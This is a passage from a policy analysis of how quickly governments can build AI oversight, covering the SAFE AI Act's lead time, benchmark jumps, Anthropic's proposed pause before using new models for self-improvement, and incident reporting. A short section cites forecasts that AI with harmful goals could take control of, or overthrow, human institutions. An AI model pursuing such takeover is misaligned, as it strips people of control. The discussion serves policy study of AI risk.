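The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and has the clearest timing problem. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait".

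Even if the bill had become law on 4 December 2026, the 18 months would not have ended until June 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by then. The timing matters especially for one of the bill's main powers, which would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim says CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If that power takes effect only with the later measures, companies might automate their research before CAISI could stop them.

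The emergency power is useful because it can begin before the government has hired evaluators to look for dangers inside the companies. But the Commerce Secretary would need to know about a danger to order a halt. Since the evaluators would probably come later, the Secretary would at first have to rely on voluntary disclosures, whistleblowers and what other agencies had learned. A simple duty to report serious incidents, starting the day the law is signed, would make the power much more useful during that period.

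Congress may also take a long time to pass anything. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. If a federal bill then took 265 days, as SB 53 did, it would become law in late September, so a signature on 1 July 2027 is optimistic.

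The White House can act faster because it doesn't need a vote. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic's proposed legal framework would allow six months after the rules took effect to hire an evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hashim says the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

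Some federal oversight therefore exists without a new statute, which weakens the assumption that oversight must wait for one. But a president can end this oversight as quickly as it began, and officials could also lose access if a company backed out of its agreement.

### How much can change during one lead time

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI reasons in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

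The rise took about eight months, less than half the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait. A rule written in March that put stricter duties on any model scoring above 50% would have covered at least two models by November, though officials might have expected it to cover none for years. Once the best models score close to 100% on a test, it also no longer shows which of them is more capable, so an agency that spent 18 months building its standards around ARC-AGI-3 might have to start again.

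ARC-AGI-3 is limited evidence because it is only one test and its scores rose unusually quickly. It doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous or can do AI research. But the rise in scores suggests that legislators shouldn't write particular tests and scores into a statute. Anthropic's framework would call for a review of its thresholds at least once a year, which is better than waiting for a new bill but still slower than the change on ARC-AGI-3.

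### Slowing AI to give officials time

Governments can also reduce the chance of being late by slowing AI development, which would change F instead of L. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and broader measures to pace frontier development. Amodei rejects a complete stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

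The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days for now and may lengthen it later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards.

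Fourteen days is too short for most existing reporting procedures. If Anthropic discovered a critical safety incident on the first day of its 14-day wait, it could start using the model to develop the model's successor before SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline. The AI Office took 22 days to send its first formal requests after gaining enforcement powers.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would give officials a realistic chance to read a risk assessment and ask questions. Chinese reviews of new models usually take two to five months, so even 90 days would be short for a full review by an agency unfamiliar with the company. Evaluators already working inside the company could use the time much better. Without them, the wait would mostly delay the company while officials tried to learn what it had built.

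In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". Häggström supposes that after self-improvement takes off, AI passes through six more generations before it reaches a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540 days. A delay of 540 days is almost as long as the SAFE AI Act's lead time.

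These totals assume that no useful research happens during a wait. A company could keep working with its previous model, so the real delay would be shorter. A wait that binds only one company could let its competitors overtake it. To prevent that, Amodei needs a law that takes effect before the fast generations begin.

### Whether alarm makes governments faster

Fear can make a legislature move much faster, and the summer's incidents offer some evidence of this. On 16 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups cited the incidents in a letter urging the Senate to adopt binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Congress had three serious bills to consider. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim regards as a remarkable political shift.

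So far, alarm over the incidents has led to new bills more than to shorter lead times. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose an 18-month lead time even after the incidents had given them strong reason to hurry. In California, the bill to strengthen SB 53 would normally take effect 529 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

A floor vote in the first half of 2027 would support the view that alarm makes governments act faster, especially if Congress also cut the 18 months. If 2027 ends with more hearings and no law, legislators probably need a worse incident before they will act. Relying on one would be dangerous, because it might be too severe to recover from.

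### Widening a channel that already exists

Cal OES already has a portal and at least one AI specialist, so if California broadened SB 53, the agency could add questions to a form and train staff on new definitions rather than start from nothing. New York will have more flexibility from January 2027, because its office will be able to add reporting requirements by regulation.

Governments can use existing channels for more than receiving developers' reports. Amodei notes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Neither arrangement requires the new regulator that the federal bills would create.

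Governments may widen the reporting duty without enlarging the office that handles the reports, leaving overstretched staff to take longer to find the urgent ones. New powers also require new skills, because staff who have only received forms won't necessarily know when to order a company to contain a model.

New York should provide the first good test of whether expanding an existing reporting channel is much faster than building a new one. If its office can add a useful question within a few months of finding a gap, using existing channels saves substantial time. If the change takes more than a year of comments and revisions, as it has at CISA, expanding a channel may be hardly faster than building one.

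### Whether late oversight still helps

The premise that late oversight can't help is the weakest of the three if AI improves gradually. Legg expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Powers that began in August 2029 would come after minimal AGI but at least 16 months before full AGI.

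Late rules could also cover companies that hadn't yet automated their research. A new law might come too late to help with the first developer to do so, but its competitors could still learn from what went wrong. Governments would still need reports about weaker models that criminals could misuse.

A rapid intelligence explosion would leave much less time to prepare oversight, which would come too late if it began after AI had taken control. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, once AI fully automates AI research. He thinks humans will probably lose control to AI with harmful goals within a couple of years unless there is a substantial slowdown. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a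 year if nothing slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect such an explosion soon. He doubts that better AI researchers could keep making large gains from a fixed supply of computing power. This disagreement is more useful than the one over dates because measurements of current progress provide direct evidence about it. One of the AI Futures Project's models assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the factor stays near 1.7 through 2027, late oversight will look much more valuable. If it passes 3 by mid-2027, governments should put almost all their effort into powers they can use immediately.

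These measurements come mainly from the companies and the groups that work with them. A government could settle the question sooner by requiring developers to report how much of their research AI now does and how much it speeds up their work. SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk might include this information, but the law doesn't require it.

### The price of acting in haste

A rushed law can do lasting damage if it satisfies the demand for action without giving officials the powers they need. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes this criticism of a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators. Hashim says the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Passing it while public concern was high could forestall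 stronger regulation later.

The damage would be smaller if a federal law set only a minimum. Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points. California and New York could then correct the mistakes of a weak federal law, though developers would have more work because they would have to follow several sets of rules.

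Rushing limits on research is riskier than rushing incident forms, which officials can easily replace. A badly drawn limit could halt valuable work or push it to another country, and companies would have reorganised around the limit before anyone corrected it. Governments can reasonably put reporting duties in place within weeks and take longer over research limits, unless evidence of an intelligence explosion becomes strong.

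Experience with the laws that passed quickly will show how much harm their mistakes do. California has had more than a year to discover that SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow, and legislators have now proposed a better one. If they can pass it in 2027 without losing the parts of the law that work, acting early will have done little harm. If companies defend the narrow definition as a settled compromise and the correction fails, the state would have done better to spend longer on the original bill.
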